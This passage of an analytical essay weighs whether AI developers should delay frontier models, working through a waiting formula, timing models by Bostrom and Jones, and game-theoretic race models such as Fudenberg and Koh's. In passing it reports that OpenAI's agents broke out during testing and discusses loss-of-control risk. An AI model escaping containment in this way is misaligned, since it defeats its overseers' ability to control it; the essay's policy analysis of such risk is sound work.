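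The value of q is the chance that tests catch the problem in a pessimistic world, multiplied by the chance that the company acts on the alarm. Either can fail without the other. If tests catch the problem in one pessimistic world out of ten, and the company acts on half of the alarms, q is only 0.05. OpenAI's missed warning before the Hugging Face break-in was a failure to act on an alarm. With q = 0.05, a developer with no rivals still gains by waiting, but the gain shrinks to only 1.7.

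The formula also leaves out the extra time that waiting gives researchers in worlds where alignment is hard but solvable. If a year's work lowers the risk in those worlds by two percentage points, the developer with no rivals gains another 1.3 and the one with s = 0.05 gains another 0.07, which doesn't change the conclusion for either.

### What evidence would be sufficient

Anthropic's 2023 document never explains what would count as sufficient evidence. In the discussion, the Anthropic employee wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without "very compelling evidence" against the pessimistic scenario, a standard that is no more specific. Without a defined standard, a company can declare its evidence sufficient at any time. A critic also complained that the company had said little about how it would sound the alarm or ensure that it did so in time.

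Under the waiting formula, a developer should keep waiting as long as p is greater than c ÷ (q × s × L), which is 5% for the developer with no rivals. A year without an alarm is weak evidence of safety. Assuming that people heed every alarm, one such year lowers p from 33% to 29%, and it takes eleven to get below 5%. This also assumes that the years are independent trials, which is as doubtful for years of testing as it is for single tests. Better tests shorten the wait. If they catch the problem four times out of five, the threshold drops to 1.25%, but three years without an alarm are enough to get below it.

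All these inputs are guesses, so they don't establish 5% as the right standard. A standard can work without a number, as "beyond reasonable doubt" does in criminal courts, but courts also have judges who gain nothing from the verdict. One commenter sympathetic to Anthropic observed that only the company's own teams seemed to have the knowledge to say whether frontier work was a safe bet, and found this "kind of dangerous". As a partial answer, Anthropic planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. The Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, followed in September 2023.

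### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If L has no upper limit, the formula can justify waiting however unlikely the disaster is. For example, if the probability is one in a million and the loss is ten billion times the cost of waiting, then with q = 0.2 and no rivals, the expected gain is 2,000 times that cost. Anyone could use the same calculation to justify halting any line of research by describing a disaster that nobody can rule out.

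The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many people to the idea of superintelligence, once wrote that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls feeling "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take Bostrom's claim literally as a guide to policy.

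The pessimistic scenario doesn't depend on this kind of arithmetic. A third and 5% are both ordinary probabilities, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. Someone who invokes a far-fetched disaster also has to show that waiting would reveal the danger and that their own restraint would reduce it. For most invented disasters, nobody could say whether s is positive. An enormous L can also count against delay, since superintelligence might prevent some other catastrophe, in which case delay risks the same loss. These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, because anyone who uses the formula still has to limit L. One way is to count only the people alive today.

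### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) mostly favours developing superintelligence quickly. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. This limit is so high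 mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A developer can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk before it launches. Bostrom's next model weighs the people who die during each year of waiting, 2.5% of those alive, against that year's fall in the risk. With a starting risk of one third, his formula gives these results:

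| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Best wait | Risk of killing everyone at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 33% |
| 10% | 5.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits are best when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The result for a 10% fall in risk is troubling, because the best plan in that case is to launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

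Bostrom then assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a complete system to study. He concludes that in many cases the best plan is to reach that point quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But in his model, all the danger comes at launch. OpenAI's agents got out during testing, and a more capable system might cause a catastrophe during the pause he recommends.

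Bostrom also considers a developer that runs safety tests during the pause. The best plan then is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails, rather than to set a fixed date. This is close to what the precautionary default requires. He adds that the value of such tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers let the results affect deployment, which is part of q in the waiting formula.

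In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers prosperity as well as lifespan. In one model, he supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but adds a yearly chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of their consumption, and the growth is worth the risk. At 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, which outweighs the growth. If people value each doubling of their consumption equally, the best policy at a 1% yearly risk is to run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. At a 2% risk, the best policy is to shut it down immediately. Jones describes both risk figures as completely made up.

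In his second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk and calculates the largest risk worth taking. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, measured by γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, but at γ = 2 or above, well-being approaches a ceiling.

| What AI brings | Largest risk worth taking, death rate unchanged | Largest risk worth taking, death rate halved |
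|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once, γ = 2 | 7.1% | 30% |

Longer lives matter so much because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. People who are already rich gain little from an extra car, but they would still value an extra century of life. Two people could therefore agree that building a system has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to build it, because they expect different advances in medicine or differ in how much they value getting richer.

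Jones's paper leaves out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the results. With the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile in some cases. Jones also thinks we can tolerate some risk while working to reduce it. In most of the cases considered in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger, even if future generations count for nothing.

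The largest omission in Bostrom's calculation is future generations. His 2003 work showed that if people who don't yet exist also count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom openly wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Haggstrom considers this an evasion, because Bostrom chose to publish the half of the analysis that favours speed and left the other half for later.

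People also differ in how much risk they should accept. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one. A small group of executives could therefore reason correctly about their own interests and take a gamble that most people would refuse. Haggstrom thinks that nobody should take it without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. The argument for speed has already reached the industry. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised it in the newsletter *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026).

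Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives a rough value for L. It comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or one living person in 130. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a catastrophe that kills everyone is about 130 times as bad as a year's delay, which is close to the 100 in the example. A developer with no rivals would gain 8.7 by waiting and lose 1. Even with the higher death rate in Bostrom's model, the gain would be 2.7. The lives lost to delay are a very serious harm, but they don't by themselves justify abandoning the precautionary default.

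Delaying benefits such as cures also matters less when a developer has rivals, because if they carry on, the cures will arrive almost as soon without it. A company that claims its restraint would remove only 5% of the risk (s = 0.05) should, on the same reasoning, expect to delay the benefits by only about 5% as much as a pause by every developer would. The reduction in risk and the delay in benefits then shrink together, so waiting is still the better choice. Waiting is worse at s = 0.05 only if it also brings losses that don't shrink, such as lost customers, staff and investment. Those losses are real to the company, but it is hard to see why they should count for much against everyone's lives.

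### Opposite worlds, opposite actions

A critic in the 2023 discussion of Anthropic's document objected that the portfolio approach suits research but not the building of models. A research group can study several scenarios at once, much as an investor can own both shares and bonds, but a company either trains the more capable model or it doesn't. The critic argued that training larger models quickly is fine in an optimistic world but extremely dangerous in one where alignment is close to impossible and deception appears abruptly. The critic found it telling that Anthropic planned to keep scaling up its models even in the pessimistic case, to gather the evidence needed to raise an alarm.

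The company's employee justified this by arguing that in many pessimistic worlds, simple safety techniques appear to work and then fail in subtle or abrupt ways, so researchers need capable models trained with those techniques to study these failures. On this view, building helps in both kinds of world. But it helps in a pessimistic world only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe and people act on it. If q is small, as the difficulty of recognising a pessimistic world suggests, building in one mostly adds risk.

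A company could compromise on speed by training new models somewhat less often, but this may not work well in either the optimistic or the pessimistic scenario. If researchers need eight months to examine each model properly and rivals release a new one every three months, a company that takes five months will fall behind and still not finish the examination.

When the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios call for opposite actions, a company does better to consider which mistake it could undo. If it stops development unnecessarily, it can start again from further back, but it can't undo building an uncontrollable system. Losing its place at the frontier might also be permanent, but that would be a much smaller loss for the world than for the company. This favours acting on the pessimistic scenario, at least for steps that could be irreversible.

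Continuing to scale up can also close off opportunities for research. The critic wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, to show it could understand existing systems before building larger ones. A reader who returned to the discussion in 2026 called this a sad missed opportunity. When the critic proposed it, a new generation of models might suddenly learn to do arithmetic, but by 2026 the gains had become fuzzy and hard to measure, and the reader doubted that anyone could still do this research.

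### The least the rule must demand

A company is following the precautionary default only if, until the evidence arrives, it holds off on something it would do if it had never heard of the pessimistic scenario.

To act as though the pessimistic scenario may be true, a company must decide before a test which results would let it proceed, and treat anything less as a reason to hold back. If it sets the standard afterwards, it will be tempted to choose one that its model has already met. Someone with no financial stake in the result should judge it. The company must also spend money on tests that a model would probably fail if the pessimistic scenario were true, and whoever learns of a failure must have the power to stop the work.

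A developer may still conclude that its own restraint would reduce risk too little to justify the sacrifice. If so, it should give that as its reason for continuing. Saying "We can't show that this is safe, but others would build it anyway" gives governments and the public a much stronger reason to intervene than saying "this is safe". Under the default, the developer shouldn't claim safety until the evidence supports it.

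Such a developer should also work to change the conditions that keep it from waiting. If all the developers in the example waited together, their combined s would be 1 and the expected gain would be 6.7. They would also lose much less by waiting, because none of them would be overtaken by another.

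## What models of a race say about restraint

Developers may race even when they would all do better by waiting together. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two main explanations, each with a different remedy.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back or race. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one of them, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other developer has the same preferences with the roles reversed.

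| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 in a prisoner's dilemma, 4 in a trust game | 1 in both games |
| Developer races | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a trust game | 2 in both games |

*The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) traces the prisoner's dilemma to 1950s work at RAND, an American research organisation. In that game, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

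In a trust game, also called an assurance game, each developer does best by matching its rival. If both hold back, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both race. These two stable outcomes are called equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If the outcomes' ranks were actual payoffs, a developer should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

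The two games differ only in whether a developer would rather race alone than have everybody hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, so it races even with proof that its rival has stopped, unless somebody changes the payoffs, for example with a penalty. In a trust game, that proof is enough for the developer to hold back, because it prefers that everybody does.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Hassabis's answer fits a trust game, while Amodei's fits either a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather see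 everyone stop than everyone race. Such statements are weak evidence of which game developers are in, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma gains if its rivals believe the statement and stop.

Researchers have mostly debated restraint between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows that the usual case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, is structured as a prisoner's dilemma. It then disputes the payoffs, arguing that the prize may be smaller than it looks and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, if so, a race raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI, so both sides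 should prefer mutual restraint, and the problem is whether each can trust the other to hold back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own probability of doom.

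Which game applies therefore depends on how large the shared danger is, how much a lead is worth and how quickly each side can respond. Formal models include these quantities.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 0.3 probability of disaster.

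A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Cutting precautions slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is better than losing by e times the level of precautions. The cost of the cut is extra risk in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

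precautions = µ ÷ (e × n),

or at full precautions if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the level. The authors also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everybody knows everybody's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
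|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity makes the race safer in every row, and it removes the danger altogether when two teams know nothing. Going from two teams to five makes it more dangerous. (There is an exception: if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own, extra teams can help slightly, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.)

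Information about capability raises the danger because teams can use it to see when cutting corners would be to their advantage. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes precautions equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), it takes precautions of only 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A team without this information has to set its precautions for an average race, and most races aren't that close.

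The model leaves out two important possibilities. Teams choose once and cannot react to one another, so no team can offer restraint in return for restraint. The model also sets the value of a disaster at 0 and caps e at 1, so a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster, but a disaster can never be far worse than a rival's victory. A developer that takes the pessimistic scenario seriously would reject that limit.

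### Pacing and racing, step by step

In September 2026, after Amodei's call for pacing, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, the firms can watch each other and change course.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to raise its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face the same yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. Only the more capable firm's level affects this chance.

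A firm's profits grow at rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at rate β for each unit of its rival's, with α larger than β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r. If they start level at the threshold, joint pacing means that both advance at speed g, so profits grow at g(α − β) a year with no risk. Under joint racing, profits grow at α − β a year until the disaster. For a firm whose profits start at 1 a year, and with a constant hazard, the two plans are worth:

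- pacing: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))
- racing: 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + hazard)

Both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard rises as capability moves further from the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

With g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and r = 0.25, the cutoff hazard is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Pacing is worth 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.67. Racing is worth more than that at a hazard of 0.05, where its value is 10, and less at a hazard of 0.20, where its value is 4.

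At a hazard of 0.05, the chance of disaster within ten years is 39%, and these firms would still both choose to race. Each would profit if only its rival slowed down, but both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so no promise or inspection could bring about joint pacing. The firms count a disaster only as the loss of their own future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted society's losses. A 10% chance of disaster within ten years, the lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate for the death of all humans, is a hazard of only about 0.01. The example's numbers are invented, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a danger most people would find intolerable can be far too small to restrain a firm that considers only its own profits.

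So far this compares two joint plans. It doesn't show that either firm would stick to one. Suppose the hazard is 0.12 and each firm had to fix its speed for ever at the start. One firm's payoffs would be:

| | Rival paces for ever | Rival races for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces for ever | 6.67 | 3.13 |
| Firm races for ever | 8.33 | 5.88 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma if each firm's speed is fixed, but real firms can change speed. If a rival starts racing as soon as it sees the firm race, the firm gets 5.88 by breaking away instead of 8.33, so it does better by pacing, which gets it 6.67. The dilemma becomes a trust game when firms can see and respond to each other's moves.

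Fudenberg and Koh prove where each outcome can be an equilibrium. Their main theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, with no memory of who did what earlier. With the example's numbers, it gives three ranges:

| Effective hazard | Better for both firms | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.10 | Racing | Racing, with no permanent pacing |
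| From 0.10 to (1 − g)α = 0.15 | Pacing | Either one |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Pacing, and no longer racing everywhere |

When the danger level is between 0.10 and 0.15, two firms that both want to slow down can be stuck in a race because each expects the other to continue. Above 0.15, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while, even if its rival never does, to spend some time safely in the lead.

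Faster safety research makes restraint easier. At g = 0.8 the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.06, because firms that follow the threshold give up less growth. As g approaches 0, the cutoffs rise towards 0.20 and 0.30. A threshold that hardly moves is this model's closest equivalent to a pessimistic scenario. Firms then need a much larger hazard before they will hold back, because following the threshold means almost standing still. The hazard might well be larger in such a scenario, but firms would have to know that for it to change their choice.

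The starting point matters too. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms race, because catching up on safety would take too long and existing systems would keep creating risk in the meantime. A pause that would fail at that point can therefore hold if the firms agree to it earlier.

In the model, the location of the threshold is certain, both firms agree on the hazard, and safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do.

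### What secrecy does

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm's rival sees a model only when the firm deploys it, a fixed time after building it. The firm can then race in secret. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

At a hazard of 0.12, a firm that breaks away in secret gets a weighted average of the 8.33 it would earn against a rival that never reacts and the 5.88 it would earn against one that reacts at once. The longer the secrecy lasts, the closer it gets to 8.33. Their formula puts the break-even point at a lag of about 3.2 years. With a shorter lag pacing can survive, and with a longer one it can't. The tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger:

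| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 1.4 years |
| 0.12 | 3.2 years |
| 0.14 | 9.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

The years follow from the invented rates, so they shouldn't be compared with real release schedules. The more useful result is that secrecy does the most damage where pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, as METR has done, could shorten the lag. In this version of the model, hidden systems cause no harm before deployment. But OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, so a firm racing in secret would run some risk itself. This might make cheating less tempting, but it would also expose everyone to a danger only the cheater could see.

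Their July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, reaches a more complicated conclusion about openness. In its model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop even if it believed its rival's progress had frozen. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first falls behind and is no safer until its rival notices.

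Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival is irrational and will never stop. When the firms trust each other little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may both stop at once or may race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms very rarely race forever. In the middle range, faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself, and when both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

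This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, for whom ignorance was safest, but the two models concern different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are, and therefore how close the race is, but can't respond to anything else. In the Fudenberg and Koh models, a firm learns what its rival is doing and can respond to it. A company that keeps its methods secret may slow its rivals, but if it hides its pace, they lose their reason to hold back. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because it could help others move faster. To match Anthropic's pace, rivals would need to know how capable its internal models are and whether it is keeping to that pace. Whether anyone can disclose this without also revealing information that helps rivals catch up is a practical question about verification.

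### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. It assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, while a country that wins after pausing has no such risk. The 15% is a judgement based on expert surveys. Among more than 2,700 AI researchers surveyed, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

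In the model, a safe win is worth 1. The most important variable is the harm from losing control, which is measured relative to a safe win and falls on both countries, whoever caused it. The other variables are the size of the lead, how much more the winner gains than the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. Racing improves a country's odds of winning. In the main winner-takes-all case, two equal countries each win half the time if they both race or both pause, but a country that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time.

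There are four possible worlds:

- Preemption: both race, since each fears the other's victory more than disaster.
- Trust: both would join a mutual pause, but neither will pause alone.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.

The authors' formulas show which costs lead to which world:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
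|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If two evenly matched countries consider losing control of AI five times as bad as a safe win is good, they are in a trust game. If they consider it ten times as bad, each would pause whatever the other did. Anyone who thinks losing control would probably kill everyone should put the ratio well above ten. By this reasoning, governments that race must either consider the outcome less terrible or put its probability below 15%.

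Those thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the outcome of the race is twice as uncertain, equal countries enter the trust game at a cost of 0.8 and pause unilaterally above 2.2, because cutting corners gives a smaller advantage. If the risk from racing is 5% instead of 15%, the trust game covers costs from 2.9 to 5.2. Its range is narrower partly because, in the model, a racer who takes fewer risks also gains a smaller speed advantage.

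Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert statements, polls and new government institutes from 2023 onwards. These show growing concern, but none measures how a government weighs disaster against a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues themselves say the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the countries choose once, as in Armstrong's, and the race ends when one of them wins. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that countries earn during the race and their beliefs about timing, which Roussel and colleagues omit. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a country that pauses can still win safely, which excludes the pessimistic scenario, in which no version of the technology is safe.

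Models of races between countries also tend to leave out war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capability is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could each believe they were stronger, or about to lose their nuclear deterrent, and fight before anyone had finished the race. None of the thresholds in the table includes this risk, which counts against racing.

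### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do in a race, whereas game theory assumes that players work out their best choice. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants in 172 pairs. The game was based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019), and safe development in it costs more and is slower.

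Each participant ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe earned more in that round. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. When the game ended, the company in front won 100 points, worth £2, but it could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

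| Maximum setback risk | Share of Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference (Cohen's d, the gap in standard deviations, was −0.03). People's general appetite for risk, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices either. The 10% group was somewhat less careful than the others (d between 0.32 and 0.34), but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

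At 90%, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though both players would do much better by always choosing Safe. In a game of average length, they would get 59 points each that way, whereas two players who always chose Unsafe would tie and expect about 7 each.

The rival's previous move was a much better guide to players' choices. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. People would behave this way in a trust game, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers caution that it doesn't establish cause.

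The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each person's first choice. After participants had themselves chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

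A setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and everyone else. The players were also strangers with a few pounds at stake and no way to talk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game, with two to five players. It found no common strategy and no consistent effect of adding competitors, and some models that could recite the rules couldn't keep track of the score. So there is still little direct evidence on how people or AI systems behave when the danger is shared.

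### A cautious firm in front, and one behind

In both Fudenberg and Koh models, only the most capable system creates danger, so the effect of restraint depends heavily on who slows down. A leader that slows to the pace of safety removes all the risk until its rival catches up, so s, the share of risk it removes in the waiting formula, is 1 for that period. After that, s stays at 1 if the rival also slows to the pace of safety and drops to 0 if it keeps racing.

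A leading firm can therefore lose little by trying a slowdown. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh analyze, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader resumes too, and its total payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed down. By the same formulas, its payoff is about 7% higher if the rival slows down as well. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of the rival joining it is above about 17%. These percentages depend on invented rates and on a lead that the rival can close quickly, though the American companies' leads are at least that small. The leader must also be able to resume racing. The same step is a much bigger gamble in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is final.

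In these models, a trailing firm cannot directly reduce the risk, because the leader would be just as far above the threshold without it. In the equilibrium with pacing, the follower races until it draws level. If it held back sooner, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and might not wait at all. This is the best theoretical support for a cautious company that wants to catch up before it offers restraint. However, it depends on the assumption that trailing systems are harmless. The GLM 5.3 test contradicts that assumption, because a model months behind the frontier built working attacks on Firefox. If each dangerous system adds its own risk, a follower that holds back reduces the total risk.

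Followers are also harder to bring into an agreement. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with a 73% chance of winning would join a mutual pause if losing control were only 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, while its follower would join only if it were 2.8 times as bad. The leader gives up less by pausing because it expects to win anyway. With a larger lead, it may even pause alone and let the follower overtake it, which is the world of Subversion. A cautious leader therefore has to make second place less bad for the follower, for example by offering it a share of the benefits.

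Disagreement about the danger would be harder to overcome. Suppose a cautious firm estimates the hazard at 0.20 and its rival estimates it at 0.05. With the rates used above, the cautious firm values pacing at 6.67 and racing at 4, while its rival values racing at 10. Even if the cautious firm opens its laboratories and proves that it will hold back, the rival will still race, because it values joint pacing less than a race. The rival would hold back only if it raised its estimate of the hazard or faced a penalty for racing.

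## The claim that someone else would build it anyway

A cautious company that can't get its rivals to hold back may conclude that holding back alone would achieve nothing. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' character, write that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to others. They call this a "calculated bet". It is a form of the replacement argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

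1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company takes part.
2. If the company stayed out, developers no more careful than it is would take its place.
3. The company's entry does little to speed up the field.
4. Therefore, by taking part, the company lowers the total risk, or at least does not raise it.

Even if a technology is certain to arrive, one company can make it arrive five years sooner. While alignment remains unsolved, those five years could matter more than anything else the company does. The first premise is therefore not enough on its own, though people often argue as though it were.

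### How inevitable it is

Every developer that argues someone else would build it anyway treats the others' plans as fixed. But the others are making the same prediction and acting on it, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. If every developer that gives this reason stopped building, only the development that continued would be independent of the prediction.

If the leaders of the four main American developers meant it when they endorsed slower progress, much of the work at the frontier belongs to the self-fulfilling part. The rest would include the work of Chinese developers, who are some months behind, and of any newcomer who doesn't believe in the danger. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an account of his decision to join the company in November 2025, considers whether a developer should follow the policy it would want everyone in the race to follow.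 He objects that some participants intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a shared policy of restraint would not stop them. His objection supports the first premise only as far as those participants can get by themselves, so it is a much better reason to think that someone will build this eventually than that someone will build it by next year.

The premise was even weaker in 2019, when Anthropic's future founders were scaling up language models at OpenAI. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao argues that nobody else was about to do the same. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT models, but its executives did not commit comparable resources until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies and investors also waited until then. Without that alarm, Google might well have acted a few years later, so this is an argument about timing. Axios reported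 that by July 2026 roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI. Stopping is now much harder than in 2019, partly because people who thought the technology was unstoppable built it.

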